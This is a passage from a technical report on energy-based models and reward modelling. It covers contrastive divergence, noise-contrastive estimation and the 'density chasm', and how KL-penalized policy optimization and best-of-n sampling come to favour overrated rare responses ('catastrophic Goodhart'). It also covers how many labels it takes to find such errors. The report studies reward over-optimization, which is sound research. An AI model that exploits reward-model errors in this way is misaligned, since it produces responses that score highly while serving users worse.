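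Osindero calls such regions "unnoticed empty modes". He suggests occasional long sampling runs from random starts, or at least a check after training that long runs produce the same range of energies as the data. He had not seen the problem in his own work and found that a mild penalty on large weights seemed to be enough, though he says in a footnote that a related problem might be hard to detect. These regions could also be missed, because people use contrastive divergence to avoid the long runs that would reveal low-energy regions far from the data.

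His thesis also includes a test on separating 16 mixed music recordings. Across 100 runs, negatives from a single sampling step worked as well as negatives from the model's true distribution. But the energy function in that test is convex, so it has no distant low-energy region for the negatives to miss. The result supports contrastive divergence as a way to learn the shape of a single region.

A related failure can occur even when both wells contain data. Suppose half the data lie in each well, but the model makes the far well deeper by 2. Half the chains start in each well and stay there, so the pushes again cancel, and the model continues to give the far well 88% of the probability instead of 50%. Preference data made up of isolated pairs have the same problem, because they don't determine the scores of one pair relative to another.

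Hinton's method also leaves out part of the gradient. Changing the energy changes where the chains end up, which adds a third term to the two above. Hinton's simulations suggested that this term was small enough to ignore, but Du and colleagues estimated it for image models and found that it wasn't negligible. They write that training without it often produces an energy landscape that is difficult to sample from. They treat this mainly as a problem of unstable training, but chains that get stuck would also miss distant low-energy regions.

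### Chains that keep going

An obvious improvement is to continue each chain from where it was before the last update instead of restarting it at the data. Tieleman (2008) introduced this method, persistent contrastive divergence, in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, aiming to draw negatives from almost exactly the model's distribution. Tieleman and Hinton, in *Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, call the continuing samples "fantasy particles".

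With one step per update, a persistent chain takes as many steps as a chain that restarts at the data each time, but it keeps its progress between updates, so it can cross a barrier that takes many steps to climb. Once some particles reach the far well, training raises the energy there. Until then, all the particles are in the near well with the data, the average pushes cancel, and nothing in the training signal drives the particles out, so they have to cross by chance. For this reason, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2017) warn in *Learning Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* that persistent chains may still have trouble moving between wells.

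Researchers have also tried to make it easier for sampling chains to move between low-energy regions. Gao and colleagues start from a version of each training image shrunk to one pixel and sample at increasingly fine resolutions, from 4 × 4 to 64 × 64, with 30 steps at each. The coarse images have a smoother energy landscape, so a chain can move between regions before finer details confine it to one. Du and colleagues keep a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples as starting points. They also occasionally alter an image, such as by flipping it, blurring it or changing its colour balance, which moves it further than ordinary sampling steps would. These methods widen the search, but none guarantees that a finite run has found every low-energy region.

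### Noise as the negative

Noise-contrastive estimation does without chains. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, generate negatives from a noise distribution q whose density they can calculate, then train a classifier to tell data from noise. With equal amounts of each, the classifier's score is

G(y) = −E(y) + c − log q(y),

where c is an extra parameter that takes the place of −log Z. The loss is −log σ(G) for data and −log σ(−G) for noise, and the best possible score is log(p_data(y)/q(y)). The classifier thus learns a density ratio, and adding log q recovers the density.

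A noise sample raises the energy at its location by an amount proportional to σ(G), which is close to 1 in a deep false well. However, how often these corrections happen depends on q, not on the model. If q puts 1% of its probability in the far well of the earlier example, one noise sample in a hundred lands there. If q puts none there, the well can be any depth without affecting the loss. Where neither data nor noise falls, only the form of the model determines the ratio.

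Noise that is very different from the data is too easy to recognize, so spreading the noise widely doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise follows the same distribution shifted to mean 10. The model is also a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and we learn only c and the mean m. With the correct m = 0, the average loss is about 0.000001. With m = 5 and the best c for that m, it is about 0.000002. The second model's loss is still nearly perfect, even though its lowest energy is halfway between the data and the noise, where almost no samples from either fall.

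Rhodes and colleagues (2020) called this gap between data and noise the "density chasm". The classifier can separate the two without learning the size of the density ratio, so its accuracy is a poor measure of the energy function's quality.

The chasm also slows training. The loss falls by only about a millionth between m = 5 and m = 0, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would need at least 200 million steps to get from one to the other. Liu and colleagues (2021) traced poor results with badly chosen noise to this kind of flat loss landscape. In a finite sample of ten thousand data points and ten thousand noise points, the two sets will almost certainly not overlap, and the loss then keeps falling as m drops below 0. The weight grew without limit in the length example for the same reason.

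Noise with mean 1 would quickly expose the error, because a model with mean 5 would do worse than guessing. But this noise would almost never include samples from a false low-energy region at 50. Training requires noise near the data for the model to learn the shape of the density, as well as noise in distant regions to correct its behavior there. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* that the method usually depends on carefully designed noise. Ceylan and Gutmann, in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, call the best choice of noise an open question.

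### Perturbed data as the negative

Energy discrepancy, the method behind the theory of Hong and colleagues' EPA loss, makes negatives by perturbing the data. In the version for continuous data, Schröder and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Discrepancies*, add Gaussian noise of variance t to a data point y, then add M separate draws of the same noise to the result. This gives M negatives y₁, …, y_M and the loss

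log [ w/M + (1/M) Σⱼ exp(E(y) − E(yⱼ)) ],

where w is a constant that stabilizes training. A negative in the far well of the earlier example would contribute e² = 7.4 to the sum, and one high on the barrier would contribute almost nothing. The loss therefore raises energy mainly where a perturbation happens to find a low value.

The size of the perturbation sets the distance over which the method can compare energies. Schröder and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, their loss differs from the likelihood loss by at most W²/(2t), where t is the variance of the perturbation and W measures how far the model's probability would have to move to match the data. If the two wells are 10 apart, W² is about 88. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 then requires t = 440, which is a standard deviation of 21, or about twice the distance between the wells. Perturbations this large are easy to use in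 one dimension, but in many dimensions they would almost never land in a particular well.

Schröder and colleagues also prove that the loss has a unique minimum, up to a constant, if the data distribution gives positive density to every possible item. Images don't meet that condition, because nearly all arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph. Adding random noise to a photograph produces an unrealistic image, which makes an uninformative negative. When they trained directly on images, the energy was low on the data and rose steeply everywhere else, which made it useless for generating new images. They then switched to a compressed representation with fewer dimensions. Random word swaps would probably have a similar effect on text, since most of them produce gibberish, from which a model learns little about which of two fluent answers is better.

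### The corresponding negatives in reward modelling

For a reward model, energy again means −r, so raising the energy of a response lowers its score. The rejected response in a preference pair most resembles a negative from contrastive divergence. It answers the same prompt as the preferred response and often comes from the same language model, so the reward model mainly learns differences between similar answers. But a contrastive-divergence chain moves towards whatever the model currently gives low energy, while a rejected response is usually fixed before training starts and doesn't change as the scores do.

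Responses to other prompts are closer to the noise in noise-contrastive estimation. They lie far from the preferred response, and the network can soon recognize them by topic alone. Suppose such a response scores 8 below the preferred one, and an ordinary rejected response scores 0.5 below it. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude σ(−8) = 0.0003 for the mismatched response and σ(−0.5) = 0.38 for the ordinary one, which is more than a thousand times as large. Once the reward model has learned to check the topic, further mismatched responses teach it almost nothing about quality, which is another form of the density chasm.

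Responses from the optimized policy come closest to the model's own samples, because optimization moves the policy towards high-reward responses. In *Generalized Contrastive Divergence*, Yoon, Kwon and colleagues (2023) train an energy function and a sampler together. Training lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the sampler's output, while teaching the sampler to produce low-energy samples, with a bonus for entropy (variety). The paper shows that this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, with the energy as the negative reward and the sampler as the policy.

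The experiments, which used only two-dimensional toy data, measured how often the energy function gave a data point lower energy than a random point from the whole area. After joint training of a pretrained sampler, it did so 88% of the time, close to the attainable maximum of about 91%. Without the entropy bonus, the rate was 51%, barely better than chance, although the sampler's output still matched the data fairly well. This can happen because when samples match the data, the two halves of the gradient cancel regardless of the energy elsewhere. A policy's good responses are therefore weak evidence that its reward model scores other responses correctly.

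A language model policy's samples also differ from those that exact training would use. The optimal KL-penalized policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so its samples depend on the reference policy and on β. Suppose the reference policy produces responses from a false low-energy region once in a million draws, and the reward there is 2 higher than elsewhere. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces them about seven times in a million. At β = 0.1, they make up 99.8% of its output. Annotators who judged samples from the β = 1 policy would almost certainly miss this region.

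Yu and colleagues adjust how strongly the negatives are optimized for low energy in a density model's loss. Their negatives follow a distribution proportional to exp(−(γ + 1)E), where γ is a positive setting, so a larger γ puts more weight on the lowest energies. With γ = 1, the far well in the two-well example would receive 98% of the negative weight instead of 88%. In practice, they draw ordinary samples from the model and reweight them, so the far well receives no negative weight if no sample reaches it.

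All these parallels have a common weakness. In contrastive divergence and noise-contrastive estimation, an item's origin decides its label: data are positive and generated items are negative. In a preference pair, both responses come from some policy or human writer, neither is noise, and a judge decides the label afterwards. Suppose both responses are independent draws from a distribution μ. With the prompt left out, the average Bradley–Terry push on the score of y is proportional to

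μ(y) Σ μ(y′) [ P(y beats y′) − σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ].

In maximum-likelihood training, the gradient with respect to −E(y) is p_data(y) − p_model(y). If the model gives y too much probability, this gradient pushes −E(y) strongly down, even if y never occurs in the data. The preference gradient has no p_model(y) term. It acts directly on y only if μ(y) is above zero, and μ was fixed when the responses were collected. Preference training therefore lacks the mechanism that removes false low-energy regions when a density model is trained exactly, and drawing more pairs from the same μ doesn't supply it.

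We could still treat winners as data and losers as noise. Let W(y) be the share of its comparisons that response y wins. Winners then have density 2μ(y)W(y) and losers 2μ(y)(1 − W(y)), so a classifier would learn the ratio W(y)/(1 − W(y)). The response's frequency, μ(y), cancels out, as it should for a measure of quality. A response that wins 75% of its comparisons gets a score of log 3, however common it is. If μ never produces a response, both densities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

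Labelling by origin would also mislabel some policy samples. When a density model produces a sample in a region without data, the algorithm can raise the sample's energy without human judgement. If developers treated every new response from an optimized policy as a negative, they would lower the scores of real improvements along with those of tricks that fool the reward model. Someone has to compare each response with another to determine whether training should raise or lower its score, so a reward model's negative phase requires human judgements as well as computing time.

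## How policy optimization finds overrated responses

A response that the reward model overrates does no harm until the policy generates it. How often the policy generates it depends on how likely the response was under the reference policy, how much the reward model overrates it, and how strong the KL penalty is.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Leaving out the prompt, the training objective is

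J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

We can put both terms under one logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log[ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ].

Dividing the numerator by its sum over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective is then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is the one given earlier:

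π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, but their β is optimization pressure, the inverse of the penalty strength used here. The formulas below convert their β to penalty strength.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the resulting policy as a Bayesian update of the prior π_ref, with exp(r/β) as the evidence. A mistaken score affects this update as much as a correct one. Rarity under π_ref also offers limited protection against overrated responses, because a response ten times rarer than another needs a score only β log 10, or about 2.3β, higher to become equally likely.

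Return to responses A and B, which annotators compared, and C, which they never saw. Suppose the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the scores of A and B are 1.10 and 0, and β = 1. Suppose also that careful judges would put C level with B, at a true reward of 0. The optimal policy then depends on C's score as follows:

| Score of C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average true reward |
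|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 75.4% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.83 |
| 0 | 75.0% | 24.5% | 0.5% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 24.9% | 8.1% | 67.0% | 0.27 |

All four reward models fit the comparisons of A and B equally well, but when C's score is 6, training lowers the policy's average true reward below the reference policy's 0.55. The average score still rises from 0.61 to 4.29, and this gain exceeds the penalty for a KL divergence of 2.5. Doubling β to 2 would lower C's share to 12.9%, and halving it to 0.5 would raise it to 99.7%.

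Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the same error affects it differently. Once C scores above A, it is selected whenever it appears among the n draws. With n = 16, that happens 14.9% of the time, whether C's score is 1.2 or 6. The KL-penalized policy at β = 1 would produce C 1.6% of the time at a score of 1.2 and 67% of the time at a score of 6. Best-of-n is therefore more vulnerable than the KL-penalized policy to small errors that change the order, but less vulnerable to large ones.

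### Why selection favours upward errors

C's score was wrong, but a reward model can overrate the response we select even if its errors average zero. Suppose 16 responses have the same true reward, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest-scoring response has an error of +1.77, or +3.24 with 1,000 responses. This happens because choosing the highest score favors responses with high errors, even though no individual score is biased.

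Selecting the highest-scoring response can still improve true reward. If true rewards and scoring errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.50 above the mean on average. Half of that, 1.25, is a gain in true reward. With perfect scores, the gain would be 1.77.

The problem gets worse when some kinds of response have larger errors than others, as we would expect of OOD responses. The KL-penalized optimum weights each response by exp(r/β), and the average of an exponential rises with the spread of the scores. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average weight is the one that a response with a score of exactly

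μ + σ²/(2β)

would get. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this "effective reward" for a single response whose reward is uncertain. The same arithmetic applies to a large group of responses whose errors differ.

Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones, which make up 1% of the reference policy's output. Both groups have the same true reward, and the errors average zero in each. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces unfamiliar responses 6.7% of the time. At β = 0.5, it produces them 96% of the time, and these are overrated by 8 on average. Unfamiliar responses would still make up 77% of its output if their true reward were 1 lower than that of familiar ones.

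An auditor who averaged the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses sampled from the reference policy would find no bias and miss the overrated responses, because the ones that policy optimization selects lie four standard deviations above the mean.

### Why underrated responses do less damage

Let h(y) be the true reward, and let π_h and π_r be the optimal policies for h and for the reward model r. If we measure both policies by the KL-penalized objective with h as the reward, the derivation above gives the shortfall of π_r, usually called its regret:

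regret = β KL(π_r ‖ π_h).

In the last row of the table, where C's true reward is 0 and its score is 6, the regret is 2.9. If the error is the same size but in the opposite direction, with a true reward of 3 and a score of −3, the regret is only 0.094, about a thirtieth as much. In that case, the ideal policy would write C 9.2% of the time, but the trained policy almost never does.

Underrating a response C can at worst remove it from the policy, for a loss of −β log(1 − π_h(C)), where π_h is the ideal policy. Overrating C can make the policy produce nothing else, for a loss of up to β log(1/π_h(C)). As C becomes rarer under the ideal policy, the first limit shrinks and the second grows. If the ideal policy produces C once in a million responses and β = 1, the loss is at most 0.000001 from underrating C and up to 13.8 from overrating it.

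The asymmetry between overrating and underrating concerns rare responses. Underrating a common response is more serious. In the table's second row, A makes up 75% of the ideal policy, and removing it would cause a loss of up to 1.39. Since only differences in score matter, lowering the scores of both A and B by 6 also has exactly the same effect as raising C's by 6.

Optimization moves the policy away from underrated responses, so it doesn't exploit them. This also hides the error, because once the policy stops producing a response, labelling more of the policy's output won't reveal that the response was good.

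*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides some experimental support for the asymmetry. It reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but that policies trained on a reward model fine-tuned to give cautious scores did better without the penalty.

### When a KL penalty fails to limit the damage

The regret formula describes a finite set of scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when the reference policy occasionally produces responses with extreme scores. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and find that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

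A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen score and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average score and a smaller divergence from the reference policy.

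Their construction picks a high threshold t and makes scores above it occur with a probability proportional to 1/t. Take 10/t as that probability. The average score then rises by 10 or more, however large t is, and the required KL divergence depends on how rare such scores were to begin with:

| Probability of a reference score above t | KL divergence, t = 1,000 | KL divergence, t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
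| Power law, t⁻³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, e⁻ᵗ | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | about 5,000 | about 5,000,000 |

With the power law, raising the threshold reduces the KL penalty for the same gain, so no value of β prevents that gain. The sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β, and the objective has no maximum.

If the true reward V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average V. The score can therefore grow without limit while the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

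Their result for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If X and V are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The weight exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), and because X and V are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. The optimal policy therefore has the same distribution of true rewards as if the scores had no errors, but its KL divergence is larger because it also favors responses with high X.

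Kwa and colleagues find the same split for a simpler kind of optimization, which accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, including independence, raising the threshold brings the average true reward back to its original value if errors are heavy-tailed, and increases it without limit if they are light-tailed. When the sum of two independent quantities is extreme and only one of them is heavy-tailed, the extreme value almost always comes from that one.

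The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely raise both the score and the KL divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about setups that cap the KL divergence or adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. Using an informal toy model rather than a proof, they argue that the cap also limits the true reward, so further gains in score have to come from more extreme errors.

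Replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence can help, because the Rényi divergence increases more when a rare response becomes much more common. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds the rise in score when the tail of the score distribution shrinks at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale. Values of θ between 0 and 1 cover many heavy tails, but not power laws. Under the same condition, the score of a best-of-n policy grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), since best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely. However, even a small rise within these bounds may consist entirely of error.

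### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were too.

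Random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama assigns it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, more than best-of-n produces with a million draws, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy achieves a huge score with a tiny KL divergence.

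The evidence covers two fairly small models and one search method. It also consists of total scores, from which Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors are light-tailed. They point out that there are too many possible sequences to search fully, and that any model with a finite context has a highest score, so "heavy-tailed" can only be an approximation. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They had to construct heavy tails for one set of experiments, but in another, they got extreme scores by attacking a reward model with chosen tokens. A reward model may therefore look safe under ordinary sampling but less safe under a determined search.

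Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent harm. Earlier experiments found over-optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because pushing a policy toward high errors may activate features that people dislike.

Kwa and colleagues also show that this takes little dependence between the error and the true reward V. Let V follow a standard normal distribution, and let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, but a score of 10 is vastly more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre response than from a response with a true reward of 10. Selection therefore favours mediocre responses as the threshold rises. They give the limiting true reward as 0. With normal errors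 it is actually 1, the top of the range in which errors occur, but in both cases the true reward stops growing.

This kind of dependence is the more relevant danger for OOD responses. In the example of A, B and C, every score is finite and no tail is involved, yet one large error on a rare response ruins the policy.

### How many labels it takes to find the errors

If developers could find overrated responses in advance, they could correct the scores before optimizing. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a developer who draws responses from a "query distribution" ρ, has experts label them with the true reward h, and uses the labels to correct the reward model. The policy then trains on the corrected reward r. In this report's notation, their bound is

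regret ≤ (κ / 2β) · Var_ρ(h − r).

The last factor is the variance of the remaining error on responses drawn from ρ. Adding a constant to every score changes neither this variance nor the policy. The coverage factor κ compares ρ with the optimal policies for r, h and every weighted average of the two. It is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any of these policies to its probability under ρ.

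Dandapanthula and colleagues prove the bound by gradually changing the reward from r to h. The regret equals a weighted sum of the error's variance under each optimal policy along the way, and each of these variances is at most κ times the variance under ρ.

When C scores 6 instead of 0, with β = 1 and the reference policy as ρ, the error's variance is only 0.36 because C is so rare. But the trained policy produces C 67 times as often as the reference policy does, so κ = 67 and the bound on regret is 12. The actual regret is 2.9. A low error on reference samples therefore gives only a weak guarantee on regret when κ is large. If the variance under ρ were 0.01, the bound would be 0.33 for κ = 67 and 0.015 for κ = 3.

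To see how many labels this takes, Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with one good response and K bad ones. The reference policy splits a total probability of ε equally among the bad responses. The true reward is 0 for the good response and −1 for each bad one, but the reward model scores each bad response at γ > 0. Labelling a response corrects only that response's score.

Take K = 100, ε = 0.01, γ = 6 and β = 1. Their formula then gives the following share of bad responses after optimization:

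| Bad responses still unlabelled | Share of bad responses in the policy's output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 80% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 4.3% |
| 0 | 0.4% |

Correcting half the errors barely helps, because the policy shifts to the bad responses that remain. The developer has to find nearly all of them, which is the "coupon collector" problem of completing a set by random draws. If every draw gave one of the K bad responses, this would take on the order of K log K draws, here about 520. But the reference policy produces a bad response only once in 1/ε draws, so the developer needs on the order of (K/ε) log K draws, here about 52,000. Labeling a thousand reference samples would find about ten bad responses and lower their share from 80% to 79%.

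Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, no query distribution needs fewer than K log K labels. They also construct a distribution that matches this bound without knowing which responses are bad. They assume that the true reward lies within some distance of the reward model. For each response, they take the highest probability it gets under the optimal policy for any reward within that distance, then rescale these values to sum to one. The resulting "envelope" distribution minimizes the worst-case coverage factor.

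Suppose the scores for A, B and C could each be off by up to 3 in either direction, which is just enough to allow C's error of 6 relative to A and B. The envelope then gives each response about a third of the labels, so a developer would expect to label C within three draws, compared with 100 using reference samples.

Labelling the output of a policy already optimized against the reward model, which seems simpler, can miss bad responses unless they are all equally overrated. If four equally rare bad responses score 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, a policy optimized at β = 0.5 writes the first in 99.7% of the cases where it writes any of the four. Labelling its output would correct the score of that response and miss the other three. Samples from the optimized policy also miss good responses that the reward model underrates. The envelope helps with both problems by giving more weight to responses that the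 optimized policy rarely writes. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes and on answers that flatter the user, where it reduced the exploitation of errors.

The label counts assume that each label corrects only one response. In a neural reward model, one label can change the scores of many similar responses, so a developer may need far fewer than K log K labels, though some of those changes can be wrong. The lower bound also assumes independent random draws, so a developer who could list the K suspicious responses would need only K labels.

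The envelope's guarantee requires the true reward to be close to the reward model, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't check this. The assumption may be least plausible for OOD responses, because the training comparisons don't constrain their scores. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption, but it does assume exact training, meaning that the policy reaches π_r no matter how rare the responses π_r favours were at the start.

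Real training learns only from the responses it samples, so whether it finds an overrated response also depends on whether scores rise along the way to it. If the reference policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, then under the earlier reward model that gives 2 points per hundred words, the exact optimum at β = 0.25 has a mean of 1,100 words. The reference policy exceeds even 1,000 words only about once in 800 billion draws, and best-of-1,000 would return responses of about 620 words. Reinforcement learning can reach much longer responses, because slightly longer responses always score higher and each update makes still longer ones common enough to sample. It would probably never find an equally rare, high-scoring response if scores didn't rise on the way to it.

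## Experiments on energy models of images and text

Until we return to reward models, "energy" again means the energy of a density model. In two dimensions, we can look for false low-energy regions by computing the energy at every point of a grid. A grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points. The same grid for a 32 × 32 colour image would have 10⁶¹⁴⁴ points, so with images and text, researchers can examine only the points a search reaches.

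### Two-dimensional densities

In *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) trained an energy function together with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into samples. The generator's samples served as the negatives, as in Yoon and colleagues' method, and an entropy bonus kept them varied.

They tried the method on three sets of points: a spiral, a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters and a mixture of 25. From the density plots, they concluded that the energy function had no false low-energy regions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they judged the plots by eye and showed no results from other methods on the same data. Such plots can also miss shallow low-energy regions, because a region with a thousandth of the peak density looks empty even though its energy is only 6.9 higher than at the peak.

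A second experiment used images made of three handwritten digits, which allow 1,000 combinations. The generator produced all of them. With four digits, it produced all 10,000 combinations, while a competing method produced 9,538. This measures the opposite error, failing to cover real data. A generator can cover all the data while the energy function still has low-energy regions where the generator produces no samples.

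Some methods, such as score matching, use no negatives. Score matching fits only the slope and curvature of the energy at the data points. *Energy Discrepancies* points out that it can't recover the relative weights of two Gaussians that are far apart, since raising or lowering a whole well leaves the slopes inside it unchanged. A deep well with no data in it also doesn't affect the loss, which is computed only at the data points.

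### Short and long sampling runs

The clearest demonstration of false low-energy regions in image models comes from Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. Their energy functions were convolutional networks, and they sampled with Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

x ← x − (ε²/2) ∇E(x) + εz,

where z is random noise and ε sets the step size. In one set-up, every negative came from 100 such steps that started at a random image and left out the noise term. After training, 100 steps from a random image gave realistic and varied digits, flowers and faces.

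Much longer runs on the same energy function gave oversaturated images that looked nothing like photographs, with energy far below that of the training data. This happened even when the chain started at a real photograph. Nijkamp and colleagues found the same defect in all the earlier convolutional energy models they examined. It had gone unnoticed because researchers had shown only short-run results.

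Short sampling runs can end near the data even when the energy function is wrong, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the data lie near x = 10, every chain starts at 0, and the energy is E(x) = −0.2x. With ε = 1 and no noise, each step moves the chain by 0.1, so it reaches 10 after 100 steps. The data and the negatives then have the same average energy, so their terms in the gradient cancel and training stops. But the energy has no minimum at 10, so a longer chain keeps moving. After 1,000 steps it is at 100, where the energy is lower by 18 and the model's density is about 66 million times as high.

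Nijkamp and colleagues observed this kind of adjustment in their networks. When the chains had little noise, training adjusted the slope of the energy so that the chains got from random images to realistic ones in the number of steps available. When the chains had more steps, the slope became correspondingly gentler. The difference in average energy between data and negatives came close to zero after a few updates, so it could not be used to detect the adjustment.

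They repeated the comparison on two-dimensional data, where the true density is known. Short-run samples from the badly trained model resembled the true density, but the density defined by its energy function was quite different and concentrated in sharp peaks.

The same algorithm could also learn a good energy surface. For 32 × 32 images, this required carefully tuned noise, 500 steps per update, and chains that continued from one update to the next. Starting from random images each time would have required about 20,000 steps per update. Long runs then produced realistic images, but raising the learning rate alone brought the defect back.

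Even the repaired models may have false low-energy regions elsewhere. Nijkamp and colleagues accept long chains as approximate samples from the model even when the chains can't move between separate wells. A chain that starts at a photograph and stays realistic shows that there is no easy way down from the photograph to a false region, but there could still be one in a separate well behind a high barrier.

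### Measuring the density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, measured how badly a classifier estimates a density ratio when the noise is too easy to tell from the data. In their simplest test, the data came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one millionth and the noise from one with a standard deviation of 1. The model had the right form and a single unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the best-fitting value was far from the true one, and neither the architecture nor the optimizer could have caused the error. Reducing the error linearly took exponentially more samples.

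Estimates reportedly usually become unreliable when the KL divergence between data and noise exceeds about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). This threshold is only a rough guide, since the divergence in the simple test is about 13 nats. In high dimensions, the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats.

Their remedy is a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turn data into noise. A separate classifier estimates the density ratio between each dataset and the next, and multiplying these estimates gives the ratio of data to noise. In the simple test, this method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes a method that keeps one classifier but replaces the logistic loss with an exponential one and normalizes the gradient.

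Rhodes and colleagues also trained energy models of handwritten digits, using three noise distributions that resembled the digits to different degrees. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel, so lower is better.

| Noise distribution | Noise alone | One classifier | Chain of classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
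| Neural network | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, a single classifier learned almost nothing beyond the noise distribution. With the copula, the model was worse than the noise, but the training procedure didn't show this. Its estimate of the normalizing constant gave a score of 1.33, which would have been an improvement. The score of 1.48 in the table and the 1.45 from a second method both rely on sampling from the trained model.

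Over a whole image, this gap means that the log partition function was roughly 65 to 80 nats higher than the estimate from the noise samples. The missing probability is probably in regions that neither the digits nor the noise samples reached, because if it were on the digits, the model would fit them better than the noise does. Those would be false low-energy regions, but Rhodes and colleagues didn't map them.

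Each classifier in the chain is trained on only one stretch of the path between data and noise, but all of them must score every new input. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in practice, though they call for a deeper analysis.

### Testing a text model on other generators

*Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) is the closest older test of whether negatives generalize for text. Each example had 160 tokens. Most were human-written context, and the remaining 20 or 40 were either the real text or a language model's version. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues trained energy functions to give the real text lower energy, then measured how often the functions classified new examples correctly, with 50% expected from guessing.

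A transformer energy function reached 91.7% accuracy on books, 88.4% on news and 76.4% on Wikipedia when the test negatives came from the same kind of generator, trained on the same texts with a different random seed. The generator's log-probability scored only 51% to 57%, so the energy function had learned more than how rare a text was.

The next test changed the generator's architecture. With Wikipedia text, training on a convolutional network's output gave 92.9% accuracy on that network and 81.2% on a small transformer. Training on the transformer's output gave 87.9% on the transformer and 86.5% on the convolutional network. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that training on the transformer's negatives, which are harder to detect, made the energy function more robust. But the transformer's text is also harder to detect at test time. If we hold the test generator fixed, training on the other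 architecture lowers accuracy by nearly the same amount, 6.4 points on the convolutional network and 6.7 on the transformer.

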